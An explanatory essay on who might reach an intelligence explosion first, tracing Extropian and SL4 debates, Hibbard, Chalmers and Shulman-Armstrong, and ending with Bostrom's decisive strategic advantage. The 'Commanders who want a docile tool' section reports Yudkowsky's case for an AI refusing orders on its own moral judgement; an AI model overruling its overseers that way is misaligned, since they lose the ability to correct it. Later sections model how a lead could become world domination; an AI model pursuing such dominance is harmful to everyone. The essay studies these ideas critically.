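# Would a military or state project reach an intelligence explosion first, and what would racing do to safety?

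## The question and the ideas it rests on

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Nobody has observed one. Since the mailing lists of the late 1990s, people who take the idea seriously have argued about who would reach one first. Some thought only a government or its armed forces could do it, or that no government would let anyone else try. Others worried less about who would win than about how a race would affect the care developers take over safety.

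Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. The step from AGI to superintelligence might take decades, and an intelligence explosion is the case in which it happens fast. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the best existing capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A state project is an AI programme that a government or its military owns or directs. Funding a company, buying its models or regulating it does not by itself create a state project. The boundary is unclear because a government can also steer a private developer through contracts, orders and reviews without owning it.

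### The intelligence explosion

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), Good imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do better still. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be" an intelligence explosion. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he thought it more probable than not that somebody would build it within the twentieth century, which did not happen. He also wrote that people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile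 enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Much of the worry about racing concerns this condition, because a developer in a hurry has less time to check whether it holds.

In the modern version of the idea, an intelligence explosion could come from many AI systems working in parallel, without a single brilliant machine. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, starts from the fact that only thousands of researchers work on frontier AI today. A developer can run many copies of an AI system at once, so automating the researchers' work could add the equivalent of millions more researchers. These systems would help build better successors, the effective workforce would grow again, and years of progress might fit into months or less. Many writers now call this process recursive self-improvement, or RSI.

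Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, though. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that ideas may become harder to find as research advances, and that the loop may stall for want of something AI cannot supply, such as human judgement, data or computing power for experiments. They therefore look for the condition under which AI alone keeps AI progress accelerating, with no growth in the number of human researchers or in the computing power for training. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is stricter than most writers intend.)

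Their condition uses algorithmic efficiency: if a developer can reach the same capability with a third of the computing power, efficiency has tripled. They multiply three responsiveness figures, and the loop sustains itself if the product exceeds one:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They set the return to research at one, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure the effect of efficiency on capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Their estimate works out to about 4.5 index points for each doubling of efficiency. If every extra point raises research effort by 15%, then 4.5 points double the effort, the doubled effort doubles efficiency again, and the loop repeats without speeding up. Above 15%,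 the loop accelerates.

Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for the middle figure, the effect of AI capability on research effort. As a rough substitute, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude, the company's model, made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 index points above the Claude model of February 2025, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, the next gain is smaller, and the process dies out unless people add more researchers or chips. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also think the return per point has been rising, so they do not rule out a crossing in the near future.

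### Where things stand in late 2026

Private companies train the leading models, and the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves on safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). AI does a growing share of their research. GovAI repeats Anthropic's report that by August AI systems were completing 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The closest outside look is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with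 a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Human researchers still control the work, and no published source shows a self-sustaining loop.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a modelling paper, finds that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. METR's figure is therefore compatible with progress that is self-amplifying or progress that isn't. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads the METR findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly progress at twice the best sustained earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation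 gives superintelligence within a year. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether it compounds, and newer self-reports make their answer less reassuring. In informal Slack polls that METR drew on, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model put their productivity at around 12 times the level without AI. A twelvefold increase over the same 16 points would be about 17% per point, just above the threshold for compounding. But the polls are thin evidence, and the internal model presumably scores higher than Opus 4.8, which would lower the figure.

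Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, mentions sceptics who complain about this loss of rigour or who attribute Anthropic's gains to fast-growing spending on computing power. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would have given others "a roadmap" for going faster. So competition already limits what the public can check about how AI developers are speeding up their work.

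### Vinge on competition and prohibition

At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, before the companies existed, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that such competition defeats any ban. His paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), used "Singularity" for the break in history he expected once technology produced greater-than-human intelligence, whether through AI or another route, such as computer networks or closer links between people and machines. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

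Vinge thought no one could prevent an intelligence explosion if the technology was possible. He argued that every advance in automation gives its users an advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", over those who abstain, so a law or custom against such machines "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He wrote that the work would continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were in deadly fear of it.

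The argument applies most plainly to rival states: if one government forbids the work, another will do it. But Vinge wrote "someone else", which could also mean a company or a private laboratory. He gave a reason to expect that someone would do the work, but no reason to expect that it would be a state. He also asserted the central step, that someone else would do the work, without considering whether governments could agree on a ban and check that others were keeping it.

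Vinge's position also contains a tension, because he did not believe that a superhuman machine would be anybody's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. If he was right, the government that builds one first gains nothing by it. The incentive to race must then come from the earlier steps, each of which gives an advantage while the machines still obey, or from competitors who do not share his view of where the steps lead. That is a weaker basis for "if it can happen, it will" than a prize at the end would be, because a government that came to share his view would have a reason to stop before the last step, though it would still have to trust its rivals to stop too.

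Vinge thought the same pressure would also make AI less safe. To those who hoped to build rules of conduct into the machine, he answered that rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than an unrestricted version, so human competition would favour the more dangerous design. This argument holds only to the extent that safety reduces capability, since competition also encourages developers to adopt precautions that make a system more useful.

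### Six claims that people run together

Vinge's argument is about whether anyone can stop the work. The dispute over military and state projects adds several further claims, and writers often slide from one to the next:

1. A state project is necessary, because nobody else can assemble the money, people, computing power and secrecy.
2. A state project is likely to be first, whether or not a company could in principle do the job.
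3. A state would seize any private project that came close.
4. Being first settles who holds power afterwards.
5. Racing makes disaster more likely.
6. A state project would be desirable.

The strongest claim about who builds the system is necessity, the view that only a state can do it, and one private success would refute it. A state could still be the likely winner without being the only possible one, for instance because it spends more once it becomes alarmed. The prediction that a government will seize a private project is hard to reconcile with necessity, because there is nothing to seize unless a private project can come close without the state. Someone who expects seizure should therefore expect companies to do most of the building, and should look for evidence in a government's legal powers and how closely it follows AI development, rather than in the budgets and chips that matter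 for necessity.

Whether the first project to reach an intelligence explosion gains lasting power depends mostly on how far behind the second project is and how much the leader can do before the second gets there. A lead of a few months could be trivial at today's pace but enormous during an intelligence explosion. The danger from racing is the same either way, because competitors who believe the winner takes everything will cut the same corners on safety whether or not they are right.

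Evidence that a state project is likely to win doesn't show that it should, because whether that outcome is desirable depends on values as well as forecasts. A person can think a state project nearly inevitable and dread it, perhaps because of what a government could do to its own citizens with such a system. Someone else might consider a state project the safest option available but doubt that any government will organise one in time.

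Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. Suppose a company uses its own data centres and its investors' money to train the first AI able to carry on AI research by itself. The government then orders the company to keep the model under guard, decides who may use it, and gives the armed forces priority. The company still owns everything, but the government controls what the system does, even though no state project was needed and none came first. Whether the government "seized" the project depends on whether that word requires a change of ownership. If a foreign rival finishes a comparable system six weeks later, coming first may turn out to matter very little. The company may or may not have skipped safety tests to stay ahead of that rival.

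## What the early Singularity debates said about military projects

Vinge never said who "someone else" would be. A few years later, people on the Extropians mailing list were arguing over whether it would be the military. *A double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the group as libertarian techno-optimists of the 1990s. They were also transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Participants included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI.

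The messages are informal, and the posters seldom gave evidence for their claims about military research. Their predictions depended mostly on what they assumed about how much computing power an AI would need, how many people would have to work on it, whether anyone could hide the work, and how suddenly the AI would improve.

### Den Otter and Yudkowsky, August 1999

In the summer of 1999, a poster called den Otter argued with Yudkowsky, then a teenager, about which technology to pursue. Yudkowsky wanted to build a seed AI, a first AI able to improve its own design. On 22 July, den Otter (1999) called this "reckless to the point of being suicidal". He preferred uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer, so that people would become superhuman themselves.

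On 5 August, in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, Yudkowsky (1999) quoted and answered den Otter's warning that once the military started working on AI, it would probably have the first one running. Den Otter could imagine somebody putting that AI into a cruise missile. He gave no reason why the military would be first.

Yudkowsky didn't dispute the prediction, and he admitted that he might not worry enough about "AI abuse". But he guessed that a self-improving AI would make a "sharp snap" from below human intelligence to far above it. With luck, early versions would be too limited to threaten anyone, late versions would be too clever for anyone to control, and those in between wouldn't last long enough to matter. A general who owned the project would have only a brief period to use the machine as a weapon.

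Yudkowsky also thought developers could hide an AI project. They could at least try to run an AI on a network of home computers with encrypted connections. Surgery to enhance human brains needs a hospital and scanning equipment, and uploading needs a huge laboratory or advanced nanotechnology. A government can find and take over a laboratory, so he saw AI as the route that officials would find hardest to block.

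Later events contradicted the argument about home computers. Frontier developers train their models in data centres full of specialised chips. These data centres cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. A finished model is easier to conceal, because anyone who copies the weights (the file of learned numbers) can run a small model on a home computer.

The sudden jump hasn't happened yet either. AI systems have spent several years in the range that Yudkowsky hoped they would pass through quickly, where they are useful to companies and armed forces and still mostly do what people tell them. A jump could come later, but people have already had plenty of time to abuse these systems.

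His comfort in a machine too clever to control also depended on the machine being benevolent. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes him as a former evangelist for AI who changed his mind radically. If the machine may turn out hostile, a short transition protects people from a general who would misuse it but leaves no time to correct the machine.

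### Secrecy and control

Other members discussed the military question in a thread called *IA vs. AI (vs. humanity)*, where IA stands for intelligence amplification, the enhancement of human minds. On 3 August 1999 Jeff Davis predicted that the military potential of both technologies would guarantee government monitoring, because the United States could not risk an adversary developing them first. He regretted this and would have preferred civilians to do the work. J. R. Molloy (1999) replied the same day that American work on AI was already secret, and that anyone on the list who came too close to real AI would soon go missing. He offered no evidence, and his claim could not be disproved, because any lack of visible military AI could be taken as a sign of secrecy. Still, it fits poorly with what followed, since private companies built the leading systems in public view and advertised each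 advance to customers and investors.

Another message in the thread, apparently also by Davis, argued that a government project would be safer. Its managers would expect a runaway and prepare for it with off switches and controlled access, and they would hold back new capabilities until they verified that they could control the system. The writer expected the government to recruit Yudkowsky and thought he would eagerly accept. Yudkowsky replied that he would, but not if the military wanted to load the AI down with "coercions". He thought such controls were technically impossible and that a free AI would always be far ahead of a supposedly controllable one.

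Vinge had made nearly the same claim in 1993. It doesn't describe current systems well, because a model that doesn't follow its user's instructions is of little use. It is unknown whether control and usefulness still go together in a system much cleverer than its makers, which was the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

John Clark (13 August 1999) thought the military would not reach an intelligence explosion first. He said that deep secrecy raises a project's costs and slows its progress by about 30%, and that the technology would matter as much to civilians as to soldiers. He cited no source for the 30%. If it is right, work that takes ten years in the open would take a little over fourteen in secret. The military could make up the difference by starting earlier or spending more, but it would have to know early that the race was worth entering. So far, Clark's forecast has been more accurate than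 den Otter's. His second reason probably explains more of this than his first, because AI had paying civilian users long before it came near an intelligence explosion.

### Why nanotechnology was the model

When the Extropians imagined a government seizing a private project, they usually had nanotechnology in mind. Keiper (2003), in *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, points out that mainstream researchers used the word for very small structures and materials, while the Extropians mostly meant an idea from Eric Drexler, an engineer and fellow Extropian. He proposed an "assembler" that could build objects molecule by molecule, including copies of itself. Whoever had one could in principle make weapons as fast as raw materials allowed.

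Zyvex, a company founded in 1997, was trying to build an assembler and had 15 employees in 1999. A *Forbes* profile relayed by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, put the company's products at least ten years off, "if they are even possible". The list therefore had an example of a small private team working on something no government could ignore if it succeeded.

In his message of 5 August, Yudkowsky predicted that if Zyvex succeeded, the US government would confiscate all of its technology unless the company kept its success secret until it could fight the government and win. He thought Zyvex was unlikely to manage that, because it would have to develop every application alone and seemed never to have thought about military ones. After confiscation, the United States might conquer the world or keep the technology secret. If the secret got out, somebody might launch a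 nuclear strike before the Americans could use the technology. He expected either a dictatorship or a war.

His pessimism came from his timetable. He expected self-replicating weapons three months after nanotechnology arrived, and defences against accidental outbreaks of self-copying machines a year after it arrived. He expected there would never be a defence against deliberately built weapons. When weapons arrive that far ahead of defences, a government has strong reason to seize the technology at once, and its rivals have strong reason to strike before it is ready.

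Yudkowsky didn't think a state project was the worst outcome, though. On 22 March 1999, in a thread about a federal nanotechnology initiative, he had preferred the government to Zyvex working alone, even though he expected the private company to be a serious contender. He argued that officials would be less naive once somebody realised that they had the power to take over the world, and that fast development and long secrecy would reduce the chance of a war between equals. The main drawback he saw was that official recognition would draw in other countries and start an arms race.

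By 1 September, Yudkowsky thought that if the company Zyvex got nanotechnology, it should conquer the world immediately so that nobody else could have it. He was replying to den Otter in a thread called *Principle of Nonsuppression*. Den Otter had argued that the US military would never drop its nanotechnology or AI research because of a civilian ban. He thought a public scare would only tighten the projects' security, which he welcomed because it would gain time, and he added that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons had been a great idea. Yudkowsky answered that trying to stop research only does damage, but that stopping proliferation is right.

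A list member who worked for a chip designer found this frightening but technically absurd. He objected that software lags years behind hardware and that programmers were barely using the computing power they already had, so nobody would wake up surrounded by death machines a few days after the first assembler. Yudkowsky replied on 2 September that people can normally keep the peace by ganging up on whoever attacks first, but that with nanotechnology the first attacker might wipe out everyone else. He conceded, though, that the first holder probably wouldn't have full capability, because that would take fairly good AI and a great deal of software written in advance. He thought this would lead to the situation described in Thomas McCarthy's *Molecular Nanotechnology and the World System*, where the most he could hope for was that a few people would leave the planet in time. He called McCarthy's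 work one of the best-reasoned things he had ever read. In March 2000, however, a reader at the Institute for Global Futures Research (2000) complained that McCarthy kept writing that nanotechnology "will" do things without overwhelming evidence.

Others had doubted the sudden jump from the start. In January 1999 Billy Brown (1999) argued that without superintelligence, people would have to design each nanotechnological product at great expense. A diamond-hard shovel would be easy, but a robot that builds nuclear weapons would require a research project costing billions. He therefore expected military nanotechnology to come "with a price tag" and the result to be closer to an ordinary arms race. He thought the transition could take anywhere from minutes to decades, depending on how hard AI turned out to be.

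Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, treated AGI and nanotechnology together as threats to military stability in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper from the late 1990s. He thought it foolish to expect a small team to build an assembler soon. A serious effort would cost billions, and the cost would rise steeply the earlier a country wanted to finish, so even a huge programme would gain a lead of only a few years over countries that spent much less. He expected a race to begin once the goal looked about five years away, with governments and armed forces coordinating industry. Until some compelling threat appeared, he expected sceptics to prevail and the research effort to stay in proportion to the industry it created.

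Nobody has built an assembler, so there has been no chance to see whether one would be confiscated. In an estimate that den Otter quoted on 25 March 1999, Yudkowsky gave 2003 as the earliest date for a nanotechnological war. He thought the most realistic forecast was such a war before 2015 and a seed AI reaching superintelligence in 2020. There was no such war, and no seed AI reached superintelligence.

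AI has so far looked more like Gubrud's and Brown's picture of nanotechnology than like Yudkowsky's. It costs billions, several competitors follow one another closely, and spending has grown with the industry. But companies have paid for it, which weakens the argument that only a state could afford such an expensive project. *Forbes* estimated that the products Zyvex was aiming for were at least ten years away. But AI developers could sell each generation of models and use the income, and the investment it attracted, to build the next.

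The list also showed how easily people read silence as concealment. On 28 February 2000 Yudkowsky reported that the 101-page text of President Clinton's National Nanotechnology Initiative never mentioned Drexler or nanotechnological weapons, and that it mentioned a $100 million programme in China. He considered several explanations, including ignorance, and concluded that the writers were deliberately avoiding the subject. Keiper's two meanings of nanotechnology suggest a more ordinary explanation, that the government was funding the mainstream kind.

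### Military money and military uses, 2000 and 2001

In September 2000 the Extropians discussed funding for AI. Molloy said the public did not need to fund it because the US military was spending millions on it. Franklin Wayne Poley (2000) replied on 25 September that this could be a nightmare. He suggested that human-level AI might only require spending some number of billions, which armed forces had, and that the resulting machines might then work on military science 24 hours a day.

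Samantha Atkins (2000) replied within hours that money was not the main obstacle. She said hardware was at least one new generation of technology away from the complexity of a human brain, and the software was not "just going to magically come together". She put such machines at least two decades away, but wondered whether to shorten that estimate because the usual guess for basic assemblers had dropped from over 20 years to about 12 between March and September. Her minimum of two decades held up well, though the guess about assemblers did not.

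On 6 October somebody told Molloy that the best people were not working on military AI, and that the armed forces mostly produced things like hopping mines. Molloy (2000) replied by pointing to the Golem Project, robotics research at Brandeis University funded partly by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. He added that the visible work was probably only a small part of the total. The Golem Project is a weak example of hidden work, because it had a public website. *Strategic Computing* (Roland 2002) gives the history of an earlier DARPA programme, which pursued machine intelligence openly from 1983 to 1993. Military money helped build the field, but a university grant is not evidence of a hidden state project.

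Spike Jones (2001) also didn't recognize Poley's rich and far-sighted military. Writing on 23 June 2001 as if he knew senior officers personally, he said that generals were struggling with an idea close to the Singularity, but that the war college, which simulated nearly everything, probably didn't simulate a sudden takeoff of AI. Budgets were tight, and the colonels who cut costs best were the most likely to become generals. Such an institution can fund research for decades without spending billions on one speculative machine.

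In March 2001, members of SL4, a smaller list that Yudkowsky had founded to discuss the Singularity, debated whether advanced AI would have much military use. Jimmy Wales, who had helped launch Wikipedia two months earlier, thought it obviously would. In his view, machine intelligence would become cheap as computers became a thousand or a million times more powerful per dollar. He imagined a machine gun that recognised its targets and timed each shot to hit enemies and miss friends, and he expected military uses "all the way up the chain".

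James Rogers (2001) replied on 6 March that weapons were held back by materials and mechanical engineering, not computing power. The most advanced American targeting systems then in testing ran on old processors, because these already gave directions faster than the machinery could carry them out. He also argued that Wales's gun could not tell friend from enemy, since soldiers often can't do so even at arm's length, for instance when the enemy wears their uniform or hides his rifle. Rogers expected machines to evaluate sensor data, help with aiming and give advice while humans pulled the trigger. He added that cheap machine intelligence would change so much else that existing military doctrine would be obsolete.

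Rogers's argument implied that armed forces had no special reason to race for AI, but he was mainly discussing how fast a gun can turn. Planning, intelligence analysis and weapons research all depend on thinking, so an AI that speeds up research would matter to a military even if it were never built into a weapon. Wales was right that computing would get much cheaper, but he didn't foresee that developers would spend the savings, and a great deal more, on bigger systems, which made the leading AI very expensive.

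### Commanders who want a docile tool

By 2002 Yudkowsky's main concern was how to build a seed AI whose goals would stay good for humanity as it grew. He called this Friendly AI and set out a design for it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He now cared about the military because of how it might affect the development of such a system.

Eugen Leitl (2002), one of Yudkowsky's opponents, thought AI was inevitable in the long run but did not want anyone to build a seed AI while humanity was still so vulnerable. Yudkowsky answered on 9 June 2002 that attempts to slow AI down would stop university and non-profit research before commercial research, commercial research before military research, and research in liberal democracies before research in rogue states.

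Part of this is plausible, since a government that restricts companies can easily exempt its own armed forces. Yudkowsky gave no evidence for the rest of the order, and he again assumed that somebody could build an AI with "computing power just lying around in the basement". If training needs a giant data centre, inspectors could find it, which makes an international agreement to slow down less far-fetched.

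One participant in the debates, Stephen Reed (2002), worked at a company with military ties. Cycorp, in Texas, was writing common-sense knowledge by hand into a database called Cyc, which held over a million facts. On 20 May Reed told the SL4 mailing list about three DARPA projects, one of which helped software pick out relationships in text about terrorism. Cycorp's first product already checked the network of a strategic military facility for weaknesses. The company also had a plan for a seed AI. It would extend Cyc's vocabulary until Cyc could represent its own behaviour, let the database govern that behaviour, and then build on that. In another message Reed wrote that if the rest of the world did nothing, AGI might well come out of NIST, the US government's standards laboratory, where James Albus worked on robot control. Neither Cyc nor NIST produced AGI. The successful approach learned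 from huge amounts of data, and private companies had the money to scale it up.

In *Military Friendly AI* (27 June 2002), Yudkowsky considered whether military work would ruin a Friendly AI. He had no plans to do such work and would have liked to answer that it was too dangerous, but he decided that his theory didn't support that answer. He argued that if a researcher sincerely believes a war is just, a young AI can advise commanders or even control a weapon without learning anything false about the researcher's values. If the researcher is wrong, the grown AI should recognise the mistake and "get over it". He also saw no reason why killing should corrupt an AI, though it might corrupt a human.

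He worried that commanders would not let the AI's moral reasoning mature. He imagined his own institute selling a simple AI for targeting advertisements, and a customer complaining that it refused to work on cigarette ads. The institute would refund the money and celebrate, because the AI had started to correct its makers' moral reasoning. A military project whose AI refused to fight might treat the refusal as a fault. Its researchers could override the AI, feed it excuses for the war, or alter it directly to make it comply. He thought the excuses would damage the part of the system meant to correct mistakes, and direct alteration would break it.

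Yudkowsky also suspected that if two opposing armies used copies of the same Friendly AI, and the copies could talk to each other, at least one would stop fighting. He thought such an AI could be a soldier with a conscience but never a weapon, and he doubted that anyone would state this in a DARPA grant or could explain it to a general.

He thought the same danger arises wherever developers answer to somebody who cares more about something else, and he said outright that this includes companies. *Military Friendly AI* therefore gives a reason to ask who can overrule the researchers, and much less reason to prefer a project just because it is private.

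The weak point is that moral growth would be hard to recognise. An AI that refuses an order may have seen that the war is unjust, or it may have acquired bad goals, and the two can look alike to the people giving the order. A commander who insists on obedience might be suppressing sound moral judgement or preventing a disaster. Good had hoped for a docile machine, and Yudkowsky feared that commanders would demand something close to that docility. Yudkowsky's preference makes sense only if the designers have already largely succeeded in making the AI good.

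### Hibbard's case for regulation

Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute had argued that government regulation was unnecessary because the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to handle Friendly AI well. It also expected any rules Congress passed to be unworkable. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Bill Hibbard (2003) of the University of Wisconsin–Madison replied that the owners of the largest AIs, not the researchers, would choose the AIs' values. He expected corporations to choose profit and governments to choose political and military power.

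He accepted that individuals would have the breakthrough ideas, but argued that they would publish them, sell them or have them while working for a rich organisation. A government might also seize the work and forbid publication, which he said had happened to cryptography research in the 1970s. In any case, the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers owned by wealthy organisations, not on a researcher's $5,000 computer. He added that the dangerous systems would be those able to form close personal relations with huge numbers of people.

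From this Hibbard concluded that only a strong public movement could force such organisations to build AI for everyone's benefit, through regulation and an agency to monitor development and enforce the rules. He compared this to existing laws on cars, household chemicals and pollution. He also complained that the institute's guidelines didn't define words like "good" and "valid", so a rich organisation could claim to follow them while building whatever served its interests. He wrote an enforceable draft regulation at the institute's request.

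A lively dispute followed on SL4. Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, suggested that much of it stemmed from how quickly each side expected the Singularity to develop. If a small team can go from nothing to superintelligence in days on ordinary computers, inspectors will arrive too late or never find the team. But a project that takes years and billions of dollars has owners to regulate and buildings to inspect. Hibbard was clearly right about hardware and team size. Companies also decide what values to train into their models, as he expected, and chatbots now talk to hundreds of millions of people. No government has yet seized a leading AI project.

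His remedy has its own problem, because he wanted government to do the policing even though he expected governments to give their AIs military and political goals. He relied on democratic pressure to keep the regulator honest, and he accused the institute's supporters of contempt for ordinary voters. Democratic pressure may restrain a country's companies and perhaps its own armed forces, but it cannot restrain a foreign military, which was the threat people raised at West Point.

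### What Chalmers heard at West Point

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) considered what might stop an intelligence explosion. One possibility was that people would actively prevent it by legal, financial or military means, although he doubted that this could work indefinitely. In a footnote, he described a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers, about whether the US military or another part of the government might try to prevent an intelligence explosion because of the risks. The consensus was that they would not, since this would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Chalmers added that one might expect an arms race once people recognized the potential consequences. On this reasoning, a smarter-than-human AI would be risky from the American government's point of view, but a Chinese one would be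 far riskier.

This is Vinge's 1993 argument, now made by people inside the armed forces. Chalmers's account is weak evidence, because he gave no numbers, he was describing an informal discussion, and cadets don't make policy. The argument fits later American behaviour, since no administration has tried to stop frontier AI, but the commercial value of AI could explain that equally well.

The cadets and staff were also answering a narrow question. They said the government would not *prevent* the work, but it could allow the work and still leave it to companies. *Snowdenizing UFAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong after Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance, quoted Chalmers and called the US defence and intelligence agencies "a top candidate" to create AGI. The writer's other reasons were that the agencies had the money, could hire the talent and had run the Manhattan Project, which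 built the atomic bomb. These reasons show that the agencies could mount such a project, but the West Point conversation does not show that they intended to.

If the armed forces understood the stakes of superintelligence early, military writers were slow to show it. *Singularity Race* (Hopkins 2022), a master's thesis by an army major at the US Army Command and General Staff College, treated superintelligence as a military revolution. But *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a later article from Marine Corps University, says that until very recently military experts could laugh at people who talked about AGI. Officers who write openly might not know about a secret programme, so these sources can't rule one out, but they make it harder to believe that the armed forces had understood the stakes since the 1990s and were quietly ahead.

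## How a lead in time could become dominance

The cadets and staff whom Chalmers met at West Point worried that a foreign power would reach an intelligence explosion first. Being first with a military technology often gives little advantage, because the second country soon has the same weapon. Carl Shulman, a researcher at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, thought AI would be different. People who expected regulation to fail often compared AI to nuclear weapons, and *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009) examined how the two differ. In 2011 he and Stuart Armstrong explained how a lead of a few months could decide who holds power.

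### From months to technological generations

Shulman and Armstrong worried more about a change in the speed of research than about automated weapons. A country with slightly worse drones can still use older weapons, including nuclear ones, to deter an attack, so an edge in drones doesn't upset the balance between leading militaries.

In Shulman and Armstrong's scenario, a state launches an AI version of the Manhattan Project and gains a few months or years in which nobody else has advanced AI. It uses those systems for research, which starts an intelligence explosion. The rival is still only a few months behind, but until its own explosion begins, it advances at roughly the old pace while the leader passes through one generation of technology after another. A lead of one generation rarely lets a country disarm a nuclear-armed opponent without being hit in return. They thought a lead of many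 generations was much more likely to allow it. This is the most speculative step, because nobody knows which inventions would find the rival's submarines or stop its missiles.

Shulman and Armstrong then asked whether a government project could plausibly get that far ahead, and looked at nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945 (the United States), 1949 (the Soviet Union), 1952 (Britain), 1960 (France) and 1964 (China). The Soviet Union took four years to follow the Americans even though its spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project, and Britain took seven despite having formally taken part in it. They argued that with a large enough speed-up, gaps like these would let the leader secure a monopoly on both the technology and military power, with far less expense and loss of life than the United States would have faced in keeping its nuclear monopoly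 after 1949.

They concluded that states have strong incentives to advance AI research and to keep control of any system that could start an intelligence explosion, either because they distrust their rivals or because they want the power themselves. This explains why a government might want its own project, but not why that project would beat a company's.

The nuclear comparison probably makes a lead look more secure than it would be. Even with a stolen bomb design, the Soviet Union still had to produce the plutonium, but someone who copies a model's weights needs only the chips to run it. The Soviet Union also didn't fully back its bomb project until after Hiroshima, whereas several well-funded AI developers are already working at the same time.

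### Multiplying the lead

The argument comes down to a multiplication. Call the lead L, and call the speed-up m, the number of times faster the leader makes progress once its explosion has started. When the rival's explosion begins, the leader has spent the whole of L at the faster pace:

gap = L × m

The gap is measured in months of progress at the pace before the explosion. A six-month lead becomes a gap of 60 months if m = 10, and a four-month lead becomes a gap of eight months if m = 2.

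The lead in calendar time hasn't grown in either case. If the rival follows the same path six months later, the gap in capability at any moment equals the leader's progress over the previous six months. It widens while progress is accelerating and shrinks back to six months of ordinary progress if the explosion dies down. A leader who wants lasting power would therefore have to act while the gap was wide, for example by disarming the rival or stopping its project.

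Theft can close the gap much sooner. Suppose the leader has a six-month lead and m = 10, and the rival steals the weights after three months. The leader has made 30 months of progress by then, and the rival gains all of it at once. The gap three months later depends on how fast the rival can work with the stolen model:

| Rival's pace after the theft | Rival's progress by month six | Leader's progress by month six | Remaining gap |
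|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times ordinary | 60 months | 60 months | None |
| Five times ordinary | 45 months | 60 months | 15 months |
| Ordinary | 33 months | 60 months | 27 months |

A rival that steals the leader's model weights and has the same chips and skills wipes out the lead. Even a rival that can't use the stolen model to speed up its research cuts the gap by more than half. In the smaller example, with a four-month lead and m = 2, a theft after two months leaves a gap of at most two months. A leader that fails to protect its weights may therefore gain very little from being first.

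### Decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom called this kind of dominance a decisive strategic advantage. A project has one if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*). This requires much more than having the best army or the richest economy.

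Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarised Bostrom's conditions for a lead to become dominance. The most important is the length of the takeoff, from human-level AI to superintelligence, relative to the lead. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. In six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union, Bostrom found gaps from about one month, for the first human in space, to about five years, for missiles with several separately aimed warheads.

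Two projects can also be in takeoff at the same time and still end up far apart, because a lead matters most at the end, when progress is fastest. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months early. After nine months of takeoff, a project's AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and three months later it reaches superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, but the follower doesn't reach the nine-month point until month 15.

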